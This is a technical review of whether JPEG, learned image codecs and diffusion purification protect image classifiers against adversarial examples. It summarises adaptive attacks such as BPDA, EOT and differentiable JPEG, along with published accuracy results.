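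In the linear example, multiplying the perturbation by 1.25 has the same effect as setting κ to 5. The factors in the tests by Guo and colleagues were probably much larger. Their main perturbation size of 0.06 is about 24 times the Carlini-Wagner average in *Shield*. However, they ran the attack for only 100 steps with a fixed weight on the label term, so their perturbations were probably longer before scaling. If they resembled those Zhang and colleagues obtained with 100 steps and a fixed c, the factor was closer to 6. In the linear model, compression would then have to remove about 83% of the perturbation, instead of almost none.

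Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet and compared five defences: JPEG at quality 75, 3-bit pixel values, total variation minimisation, image quilting, and averaging the predictions for 30 random crops. The classifier's clean accuracy was 76%. They tested it in three situations:

- **Ordinary network, attacker has its weights.** Cropping gave the right label for 40% to 60% of attacked images, and total variation minimisation and quilting for 30% to 40%.
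- **Network retrained on transformed images, attacker has only the original network.** All five defences improved dramatically. Quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks even when the normalised size was close to 0.08.
- **Retrained network, attacker has its weights too.** JPEG and 3-bit values were weak defences. Against Carlini-Wagner perturbations of size 0.06, accuracy was 48% with total variation minimisation, 41% with cropping and 31% with quilting.

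The paper plots JPEG's accuracy at each size without listing the values, but its conclusion about the last case is clear. The difference between the two retrained cases suggests that much of JPEG's improvement came from the attacker having the wrong network.

Quilting and total variation minimisation may have an advantage because they discard far more of the input. On the ordinary network, accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues partly credit the methods' randomness, which makes them hard to predict, but the attacker in these tests did not know about the defence and so did not try to predict it.

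### Larger perturbations need heavier compression

FGSM has no κ, but raising its budget ε similarly tests compression against perturbations that are far from minimal. Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG at quality 75 undid much of the damage from FGSM with ε = 1. At ε = 5 and 10, JPEG hardly raised the probability that the network gave to the label it had originally chosen. Even the largest of these perturbations was barely visible, so the researchers concluded that JPEG is far from a solution.

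That test used a single quality factor, which compressed the images too lightly to counter the larger perturbations. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, varied both the attack and the compression. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM). They set the compression by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that falls as the codec's error grows. The table gives accuracy in per cent after JPEG, along with the root-mean-square error in pixel-value steps equivalent to each PSNR.

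| JPEG setting | Error in steps | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 1.6 |
| 31 dB | 7.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 3.1 |
| 28 dB | 10.2 | 50.2 | 31.9 | 28.3 | 22.9 |
| 25 dB | 14.3 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
| 23 dB | 18.0 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

The best setting moved from 28 dB to 25 dB to 23 dB as ε rose from 5 to 10 to 20. Without compression, the larger FGSM perturbations were slightly less harmful than the smaller ones. They gave the attacker an advantage only after compression, which they survived better.

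JPEG's rounding of DCT coefficients explains why the best quality factor falls. If FGSM moves each value in a channel up or down by ε in a nearly random pattern, it typically changes each coefficient by about ε. Where the original coefficient is close to zero, a quantisation step of 4ε erases about 95% of these changes. Doubling ε therefore doubles the step that JPEG needs. The same step erases any image detail with a coefficient below 2ε, so clean accuracy falls too. Accuracy on attacked images peaks at the point where further compression would remove more useful detail than perturbation.

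For a minimal perturbation, that peak is at or near the lightest compression setting, as *Shield* showed. A higher κ makes the perturbation larger and should move the peak towards heavier compression, but how far it moves will also depend on how the perturbation is distributed across frequencies.

JPEG2000 handles heavy compression better than JPEG because it uses wavelets (wave patterns of limited extent) across the whole picture instead of separate 8 by 8 blocks. The difference was clear when Aydemir and colleagues reduced each image to the smallest file their software could produce, about 5 kilobytes for JPEG2000 and 9 to 11.5 for JPEG.

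| Attack | JPEG, smallest file | JPEG2000, smallest file |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 47.5 | 63.4 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 40.0 | 52.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 20 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| BIM, ε = 15 | 22.9 | 51.1 |

At equal PSNR, neither codec was consistently better. The study does not show how much this level of compression would reduce accuracy on clean images, because it does not report their accuracy at the same settings. The defender has to choose one setting for all images without knowing how large the perturbation will be. At ε = 20, no setting of either codec brought accuracy above 43%.

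## Does compression still work when the attacker plans for it?

Compression gives little protection against an adaptive attacker, who plans for the codec. In one test, such an attack cut accuracy from 65% to below 1% while changing pixel values by an average of only about 1.5 steps out of 255. Compression can still force the attacker to make a larger change, mainly when the quality factor is low or the attacker doesn't know it.

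### The smallest change that survives the codec

The adaptive attacker needs the smallest perturbation r that gives C(g(x + r)) ≠ C(g(x)), where C is the classifier and g is the codec. Suppose a toy classifier uses a single DCT coefficient and outputs "turtle" if it is above 5 and "whale" otherwise. The picture's coefficient is 2, so an attacker unaware of the codec adds slightly more than 3. If the codec rounds to multiples of 24, the altered coefficient decodes to 0 and the classifier still outputs "whale". An adaptive attacker adds slightly more than 10, which raises the coefficient above 12. It then decodes to 24, and the classifier outputs "turtle". In this example, compression forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation but doesn't prevent the attack.

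Rounding can also make the minimal perturbation smaller. Suppose a coefficient is 11, the step size is 24 and the classifier's threshold is 20. An attacker unaware of the compression has to add 9, while an adaptive attacker needs to add only slightly more than 1, because the coefficient then rounds up to 24. A photograph has tens of thousands of coefficients, and an attacker who knows the step sizes can look for those near a rounding threshold.

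### Why rounding blocks gradients

The harder part for the attacker is finding the perturbation, because most attacks use gradients and rounding removes the useful ones. In the toy example, every coefficient between −12 and 12 decodes to 0, so the derivative is zero within that range. At the thresholds the output jumps, and no derivative exists. The gradient of the whole system is the product of the derivatives of its steps, so a zero at the rounding step makes it zero.

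*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) presents a method for altering personal photographs so that image generators can't learn to imitate the people in them. In its measurements, the gradient through standard JPEG was exactly zero at every pixel. Changing only the rounding step made it non-zero at every pixel.

According to Cornelius and colleagues, Shield's designers argued that this would deny the attacker any useful gradients. But a zero gradient only stops attacks that rely on gradients, and small perturbations can still change the label. This weakness, called gradient masking, also defeated defensive distillation.

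### Two ways to recover a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each round of the attack has two parts:

1. Going forwards, the attacker runs the real codec and the classifier on the altered image.
2. Going backwards, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the decompressed image and applies it to the original pixels, as if the codec had changed nothing.

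If f is the loss and g(x) is the decompressed image, BPDA uses ∇f at the point g(x) in place of the gradient of f(g(x)). This is reasonable because a decompressed image is nearly the same as the original. In the toy example, the score for "turtle" rises with the coefficient, so the attack raises the coefficient in every round. The output stays the same until the coefficient passes 12, and then the label changes.

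Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more rounds than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that the forward pass should keep the real, non-differentiable step. Against two other defences, using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

The other tool is differentiable JPEG, a copy of the codec in which a function with a usable slope replaces rounding. In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, proposed

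⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³,

where ⌊x⌉ is x rounded to the nearest whole number. For x = 2.3, ordinary rounding gives 2, with a slope of 0. The cubic version gives 2 + 0.3³ = 2.027, with a slope of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. The result is never more than 0.125 away from the true rounded value. The function isn't smooth everywhere, however, because it jumps from 2.125 to 2.875 at x = 2.5.

The cubic function directs the attack towards coefficients near a rounding threshold, while BPDA treats all coefficients alike. For example, when the encoder divides a coefficient of 2 by the step size of 24, the result is 0.083, where the cubic function's slope is only 0.02. A coefficient of 11 becomes 0.458, where the slope is 0.63.

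### JPEG against an attack that includes JPEG

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They computed gradients through the differentiable copy and measured accuracy with a real JPEG encoder. They rounded every input to 8-bit values, with or without JPEG, so rounding can't explain the differences between the columns below. The table gives accuracy in per cent under untargeted iterated FGSM, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale. "All four" means the attacker combined gradients from the three JPEG qualities and from the network without JPEG.

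| ε | Attacker's gradients | Mean L2 | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no attack | 0 | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| 1 | no JPEG | 1.00 | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | quality 25 | 0.97 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| 1 | all four | 1.02 | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| 3 | no JPEG | 2.24 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| 3 | quality 50 | 2.13 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
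| 3 | all four | 2.42 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

With ε = 3, accuracy at JPEG quality 50 was 30.4% under the ordinary attack and 0.6% under an attack designed for that quality. The ordinary attack left 0.2% accuracy without JPEG, and its perturbation was slightly longer. Heavier compression resisted slightly better. With ε = 1, an attack designed for quality 25 left 12.9% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary attack on the undefended network.

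An attack designed for one compression quality often fails at another. The attack on quality 25 left 62.2% accuracy when the defender didn't compress at all, so keeping the quality secret gives the defender some protection. Combining the gradients for different qualities removes most of that protection. Shin and Song gave more weight to the versions where the loss was still low, which focused the attack on the qualities where it was working least well. With ε = 3, the combined attack left at most 10.6% accuracy at any quality.

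The "691×" in the paper's abstract comes from a targeted attack with ε = 7. At quality 25, the unaware attack produced the chosen label for 0.1% of images, and the combined attack did so for 69.1%. The ratio is large mainly because the baseline is a single image out of 1,000. The 69.1% success rate is more useful, and it rose to 82.9% with ε = 9.

### Other input transformations

Athalye and colleagues attacked all five transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues, using BPDA against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. They tested Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, assigned each picture a random target class, and searched for perturbations with a form of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

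In the original tests, the best of the five defences kept accuracy above 60% against perturbations with a normalised L2 size of 0.01. At the same size, the new attack reduced accuracy under the strongest defence to 0% and made the model output the target label every time. Athalye and colleagues give no separate result for JPEG, but Guo and colleagues had already found it weaker than total variation minimisation and quilting.

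The paper gives two values for the root-mean-square change, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Only the smaller value fits a normalised size of 0.01, since the pixel values of a typical photograph have a root-mean-square of about 0.5. A change of 0.005 is about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including these transformations. Seven depended on missing or misleading gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

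Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is only masking its gradients. One is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one. Another is that the model keeps some accuracy even when the attacker may change the picture without limit. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so the attack must be failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness.

### A closer copy of JPEG

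Shin and Song's copy of JPEG leaves out several details that *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) adds. A real encoder rounds the entries of its quantisation table down to whole numbers and keeps them within a fixed range, and a real decoder clips pixel values to the valid range.

*Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023), the thesis that contains this work, compares the copies with a standard encoder on 14 test images. The table converts the average PSNR into an approximate root-mean-square error in pixel-value steps. The copy in the last row uses exact rounding in the forward pass and an approximation only in the backward pass, as BPDA does.

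| Copy of JPEG | Error, qualities 1–10 | Error, qualities 11–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and Song | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Reich, approximate rounding | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Reich, exact rounding forwards | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The thesis also tests whether the gradients are useful by attacking ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with FGSM and iterated FGSM, then checking the results with real JPEG. Reich and colleagues describe the attack results as strong. The improved copy matters most at very low JPEG qualities, where Shin and Song's copy is least accurate. Shin and Song's copy was already good enough to defeat the defence at qualities 25 to 75.

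### Random compression and the attack on Shield

Random compression poses another problem for the attacker, because a perturbation that works against one random choice may fail against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) solves this by optimising the expected value of f(t(x)), where t is a random transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so in each round the attacker draws several transformations and averages their gradients. Against one random defence, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per round gave useful gradients.

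Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible", and the strongest attack they tried left the classifier 32.8% accurate. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero while changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

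Shield chooses one of four JPEG qualities for each 8 by 8 block. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks, so there are too many combinations to try. Cornelius and colleagues found that it was enough to compress the whole image at each of the four qualities. They ran each copy through Shield's four networks and averaged the 16 sets of logits. Neither ordinary JPEG nor Shield's majority vote has a useful gradient, so they used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG for the compression and the averaged logits in place of the vote.

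They then ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each time targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table shows Shield's accuracy against attackers with different knowledge.

| Attacker | Shield's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| Unaware of JPEG, uses one ordinary network | 38.1% |
| Plans for JPEG, has trained one network | 30.3% |
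| Plans for JPEG, has trained four networks | 21.4% |
| Plans for JPEG, has one of Shield's networks | 20.3% |
| Plans for JPEG, has all of Shield's networks | 1.7% |

The attacker with full knowledge also obtained the chosen label for 64.3% of the images, while attackers without any of Shield's own weights never did. Randomizing the compression quality of each block therefore gave almost no protection once the attacker knew the networks, though keeping the weights secret still helped. But the perturbation budget was four times the ε = 4 used in the original Shield tests, so the experiment doesn't show how small a perturbation would have been enough.

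Cornelius and colleagues also found that the original Shield code cropped images to their centre during evaluation, which the attacks hadn't allowed for. Some new adversarial images failed against the released code but worked once the researchers turned the cropping off. They concluded that cropping had contributed significantly to Shield's reported robustness. If the tests of plain JPEG used the same code, cropping may also explain part of the recovery credited to compression in those tests.

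### Compression as one layer among several

Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, the Shield group's own account, presents compression as one part of a defence that also includes retraining and voting. Cornelius and colleagues add that attackers in practice rarely know every part of a system.

They also tried to strengthen the other layers. Shield's four networks started from the same pre-trained weights, and the average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.64. Training the networks separately from scratch reduced this to 0.42 and lowered the success rate of the targeted attack with full knowledge from 64.3% to 48.9%. However, it hardly helped the system classify images correctly, and accuracy was still only 2.2%. Athalye and colleagues similarly note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

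Some later defences combine random changes with steps that block gradients. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reports accuracies of 54% and 58% for two such defences against BPDA combined with EOT, while two simpler random defences fell below 20%. The paper attributes the result largely to a non-differentiable step that both hides gradients and removes perturbations. These accuracies are hard to interpret because a better approximation of that step might make the attack much stronger.

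*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a similar defence, which randomly masks pixels and then reconstructs the image. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random masks. The paper recommends doing so with EOT, and using BPDA only for the reconstruction, since the masking step already has a gradient. It also suggests attacks that use the classifier's output scores instead of its gradients.

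### A Carlini-Wagner attack that includes JPEG

Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, added a differentiable version of JPEG to the Carlini-Wagner attack. They tested one version of the attack that assumes a fixed JPEG quality and another that queries the target system once per image and searches for the best quality to attack. The table gives the average distortion on the paper's scale and the success rate after JPEG compression.

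| Attack | Distortion | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Carlini-Wagner | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With JPEG at a fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With JPEG and a quality search | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The fixed quality was evidently 80, where the JPEG-aware attack succeeded six times as often as the plain one with only 3% more distortion. At quality 90 it did worse than the plain attack despite the lighter compression, the same specialisation that Shin and Song observed. The quality search solved this problem but increased the distortion by 82%.

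About a third of the attacks still failed. The success rate with the search was nearly the same at all three JPEG qualities, so the failures probably come from the attack's own settings rather than from JPEG.

### How much larger does the perturbation have to be?

An attacker who knows the quality factor needs little or no extra distortion to overcome moderate compression. Soares de Souza and colleagues needed 3% more distortion at quality 80, and Shin and Song needed no increase in perturbation length at quality 50.

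An attacker who doesn't know the JPEG quality needs a larger perturbation. Besides the 82% increase with the quality search, Shin and Song's results allow a rough estimate of how much larger. Without JPEG, a perturbation with a mean L2 norm of 1.00 reduced accuracy to 1.6%. To reduce accuracy to about 10% or less at every quality, they needed a norm of 2.42. They didn't test any budget between ε = 1 and ε = 3, so the true factor may be well below 2.4.

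Athalye and colleagues tested perturbations of size 0.01, about four times the Carlini-Wagner average in the *Shield* tests. These defeated transformations stronger than JPEG and made the network output a label the attacker had chosen. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that JPEG increases the necessary perturbation by at most a small factor.

None of these tests compares the minimal perturbation for the same images with and without JPEG. Running a minimum-norm attack such as DDN or ALMA through an accurate differentiable JPEG could provide this comparison. Soares de Souza and colleagues report the closest data, but they average the distortions over all three JPEG quality settings, and each attack may have succeeded on different images.

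An attacker can also make the change less visible by choosing which frequencies to alter. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) altered the JPEG coefficients directly and compared the success rate with how visible the change was. Altering medium frequencies often gave the best trade-off, especially when the defender used JPEG, and changing only brightness was more efficient than changing colour as well. Both results fit JPEG's design, which discards more information from colour and high frequencies. Changing the codec may make attacks harder than adjusting JPEG's settings does, as Räber and colleagues found that learned codecs that produce realistic images were substantially more resistant.

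## Do learned image codecs defend better than JPEG?

The best learned codecs protect a classifier better than JPEG does against an adaptive attacker, but the protection is weak. In the most thorough test, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 19% with a codec designed to produce realistic pictures and 0.3% with JPEG. Even without an attack, that codec lowered accuracy from about 81% to 62%.

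### How a learned codec works

A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed steps with neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a set of numbers and rounds them to form a compact code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. Developers train the two networks together to minimise

file size + λ · distortion − β · realism,

where λ and β set the weight of the last two terms. Distortion is the average difference between each reconstructed image and its original. Realism measures how closely the reconstructed images, as a group, match natural photographs. Researchers usually estimate it with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features that a pretrained network finds in the two groups.

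Low distortion and realism conflict. Suppose the code doesn't record whether a pixel in a patch of gravel is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. If the decoder outputs grey (0.5), the squared error is always 0.25, the lowest average possible, but the gravel becomes a flat grey surface. If it picks black or white at random, the result looks like gravel, but the average squared error doubles to 0.5. Codecs trained only for low distortion therefore tend to blur texture, while realistic codecs fill in plausible texture.

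Filling in texture might also remove an attack. If a perturbation is hidden in the texture of some leaves, the encoder may discard that texture and the decoder may generate plausible new texture in its place. The classifier then receives an image without the perturbation, and without the blur and blocks that can confuse it in heavily compressed pictures. However, the new texture depends on the code, so an attacker who can change the code can also influence the texture.

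### Early results came from weak attacks

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *ComDefend*, trained one network to reduce each pixel from 24 bits to 12 and another to restore the picture, using only clean CIFAR-10 images. With an L-infinity limit of 8 steps, DeepFool cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% and Carlini-Wagner cut it to zero. ComDefend restored accuracy to 88% and 87%, close to the clean accuracy of 91%. On ImageNet, it restored a ResNet-101's accuracy to only 53% and 54%, and lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 67%.

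Those attackers did not plan for ComDefend. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested an attacker who did, but had no access to the network's weights. This attacker asks the defended system to label training images, trains a copy on the answers and attacks the copy. On CIFAR-10, ComDefend did about as well as no defence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points.

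In *(Compress and Restore)N*, Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues (2023) combined ordinary JPEG with networks that remove its artefacts. Their defence compresses the image at a random quality between 20 and 60, restores it with a network trained for a similar quality, and repeats this three times. They attacked it with BPDA, which replaces a missing gradient with an approximation, and averaged the gradients over ten random runs of the defence. With perturbations of up to 8/255, ResNet-50 kept 91.4% accuracy when the qualities were random and 31.7% when the quality was fixed at 40.

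Surprisingly, the same attack without averaging reduced accuracy more, to 86.5%. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that switching between restoration networks makes the average hard to estimate, but ten runs may have been too few.

In April 2025, Räber and colleagues compared JPEG with two learned codecs: ELIC, designed for low distortion, and HiFiC, designed for realism. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) under ten steps of iterated FGSM at 8/255. The adaptive attacker computes gradients through the codec.

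| Codec | Bits per pixel | ResNet-50, unaware | ResNet-50, adaptive | ViT, unaware | ViT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 98.5 | 21.0 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 98.1 | 29.3 | 96.8 | 19.6 |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 96.2 | 20.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |

The learned codecs had their biggest advantage over JPEG on the vision transformer against an unaware attacker, but much of that advantage came from the choice of JPEG quality. At quality 10, JPEG raised the transformer's accuracy under the same attack from 56.5% to 92.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.2%. Against the adaptive attacker, ELIC did best on both networks, but all three codecs lost most of their protection.

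Räber and colleagues also reported that repeated compression helped greatly. After five rounds of JPEG, ResNet-50 kept more than 90% accuracy at 8/255, even when the attacker computed gradients through every round. Their next paper, *Keep It Real* (August 2025), attributed this mainly to gradient masking. On ImageNet, a classifier behind 50 rounds of JPEG kept 67.9% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attacker used gradients from a single round. This was close to the 5.5% kept with one round of JPEG. Gradients from a long chain were of little use even against a classifier with no defence, which kept 78.9% accuracy when attacked with gradients from 25 rounds.

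### How much does realism help?

*Keep It Real* is the main test of learned codecs against adaptive attackers. Räber and colleagues ran most experiments on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 as classifiers. They attacked with PGD, using ten steps by default and L-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They tested Hyperprior, a codec trained for low distortion, and HiFiC, its realistic counterpart. They also tested MRIC and CRDR, which have an adjustable realism setting, so each can produce either low-distortion or realistic images.

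The team tried several ways to attack each codec:

- PGD with gradients from the classifier alone, as an unaware attacker would use;
- white-box PGD, with gradients through both classifier and codec;
- basic BPDA, which ignores the codec when computing gradients;
- BPDA with a substitute, a separate network trained to imitate the codec, which supplies the gradients;
- an attack that ignores the classifier and tries to make the codec distort the picture as much as possible;
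- for MRIC and CRDR, white-box PGD with gradients from a different realism setting.

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent at 4/255 for the first four.

| Codec | No attack | Unaware PGD | White-box PGD | BPDA | BPDA with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
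| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | not tested | not tested |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Against the most effective attack on each codec, the realistic version always did better than its less realistic counterpart. The same was true on the vision transformer, where high realism raised CRDR's accuracy from 14% to about 28%. JPEG's accuracy was 0.9%.

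Ten steps are too few for a convincing test, so Räber and colleagues also ran white-box PGD for 400 steps on 5,000 images.

| Codec | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.02 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14 | 19.60 | 7.68 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02 | 36.92 | 19.22 | 6.46 | 1.30 |

Part of the gap between the two CRDR settings comes from clean accuracy, because the classifier mislabels more than half the images at the low-realism setting even without an attack. But higher realism also helps under attack. At the high-realism setting, 31% of the images classified correctly without an attack were still classified correctly at 4/255, compared with 17% at the low-realism setting and 0.4% with JPEG.

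### Hyperprior: robust only on paper

Hyperprior had by far the best white-box result. The attack at 4/255 did not reduce its accuracy, which was 78.84%, compared with 78.73% on clean images.

Other results in the table show that this wasn't real robustness. An attacker who ignored the codec cut accuracy to 48.8%, doing much better than one who had its exact gradients. Extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so the codec's gradients must have been misleading. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the gradients with random numbers. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 79.2% with the random numbers and 78.9% with the real gradients.

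They then trained a substitute for the codec, a U-Net (a network that takes an image and outputs another image), to reproduce Hyperprior's output from clean and noisy inputs. When the attack used the U-Net's gradients, accuracy fell to 0.98% at 4/255 and 0.02% at 8/255. This showed that small perturbations could defeat Hyperprior, but white-box PGD had failed to find them.

### Is realistic compression really robust?

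Räber and colleagues argue that realism provides genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. Their best evidence is that white-box PGD, which uses the codec's true gradients, was more effective against high-realism CRDR at 4/255 than either form of BPDA. With a large budget and 400 steps, it also reduced accuracy almost to zero, which it could not have done if the gradients had been useless. Gradients are less reliable when the loss changes irregularly around an image, but the team found about the same irregularity in both CRDR settings, so realism didn't appear to add masking.

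However, both settings were about six times as irregular as the classifier alone, and other results suggest that CRDR partly masks its gradients. At 16/255, ten-step PGD left high-realism CRDR with 13.9% accuracy, while the substitute network reduced it to 8.0%. At 8/255, gradients from a lower realism setting reduced accuracy to 21.2%, compared with 23.9% for the codec's own gradients. The 400-step tests used only the codec's own gradients, so combining these methods might reduce accuracy further. The 19% figure is therefore an upper limit on CRDR's robust accuracy.

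Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of attack steps. At 4/255, high-realism CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. The decline had slowed but not stopped. Running an attack for longer is a useful way to check whether its results have settled. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for models that process both images and text, extends its adaptive attack from 60 steps to 180 for this purpose.

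Realism may still plausibly help by avoiding damage to the picture. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that compression reduces the logit margin of clean images and brings the decision boundary closer. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests, FGSM reduced accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on JPEG-compressed ones. Their attacker alters the image after compression, which a compression defence normally prevents, and they did not test learned codecs. But a codec that leaves fewer artefacts should reduce the margin less.

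Realistic compression does not help classifiers that are already robust. Räber and colleagues added CRDR to 11 of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, using a lighter setting that lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.7 points. Robust accuracy fell for every classifier at every budget, by 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255. Without the codec, these classifiers kept 58% to 71% accuracy at that budget, far more than the roughly 36% that an ordinary ResNet-50 with CRDR reached against ten-step PGD. The team suggests that compression may remove features these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers are too closely fitted to uncompressed images and PGD noise.

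### Does a learned codec make the minimal perturbation larger?

*Keep It Real* reports results only for fixed L-infinity budgets, so it doesn't give the length of the minimal perturbation. In the April 2025 paper, Räber and colleagues ran two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, through each codec on Imagenette. They counted an attack as successful only if its perturbation was below a given L2 norm. The next table compares these results with iterated FGSM. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an L-infinity budget of 2/255 limits the perturbation's L2 norm to about 3.0, and 4/255 limits it to about 6.1. All figures are ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, and the attacks use gradients through the codec where there is one.

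| Defence | Carlini-Wagner, L2 up to 4 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 up to 8 | DeepFool, L2 up to 8 | Iterated FGSM, L2 up to 3.0 | Iterated FGSM, L2 up to 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 19.3 | 44.7 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 51.8 | 28.1 | 70.8 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| ELIC | 95.8 | 42.9 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 53.8 |
| HiFiC | 97.2 | 86.8 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 37.9 |

HiFiC did very well against a Carlini-Wagner attack that was far weaker than it could have been. The attack used a fixed c of 1 and only 50 steps, and the undefended network kept 94.4% accuracy at an L2 limit of 4. Iterated FGSM reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11.1% with smaller perturbations. HiFiC did worse than JPEG against DeepFool, but that attack was also unusually weak, failing on 44% of undefended images at any perturbation size. These minimum-norm results therefore reflect the attacks' settings more than the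 codecs' strength as defences.

Iterated FGSM gives a better estimate. JPEG kept 42% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. To reduce accuracy to the same level, the attacker needed two to three times that budget against ELIC and less than twice that budget against HiFiC. These ratios come from attacks of only ten steps on an easy dataset, and the longer attacks in *Keep It Real* suggest that more steps would lower accuracy further.

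Ferrari and colleagues also ran minimum-norm attacks with full access to their random defence. Under DeepFool, ResNet-50's accuracy was 12.2% with plain JPEG and 88.8% with the full defence. But they describe averaging over random qualities only for BPDA, so DeepFool may have used a gradient that no longer applied when the defence drew new qualities.

### Diffusion purification is slower and somewhat stronger

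Diffusion models can also replace an image with a realistic version of itself. They add random noise to the input, which masks some of the perturbation, and then remove the noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this defence, called DiffPure, and described it as too slow for real-time use. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed stronger tests and an improved version of the defence.

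Räber and colleagues found that the improved version took over 60 minutes to process 100 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds and the classifier itself took 0.5 seconds. ELIC and HiFiC are about as fast as CRDR. In the earlier tests, classifying an image took 5 milliseconds without a defence, 8 with JPEG and 14 with either learned codec.

The next table gives the published comparison on ImageNet, with accuracy in per cent under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

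| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 75.48 | 38.71 |
| Improved diffusion defence | 66.21 | 42.15 |
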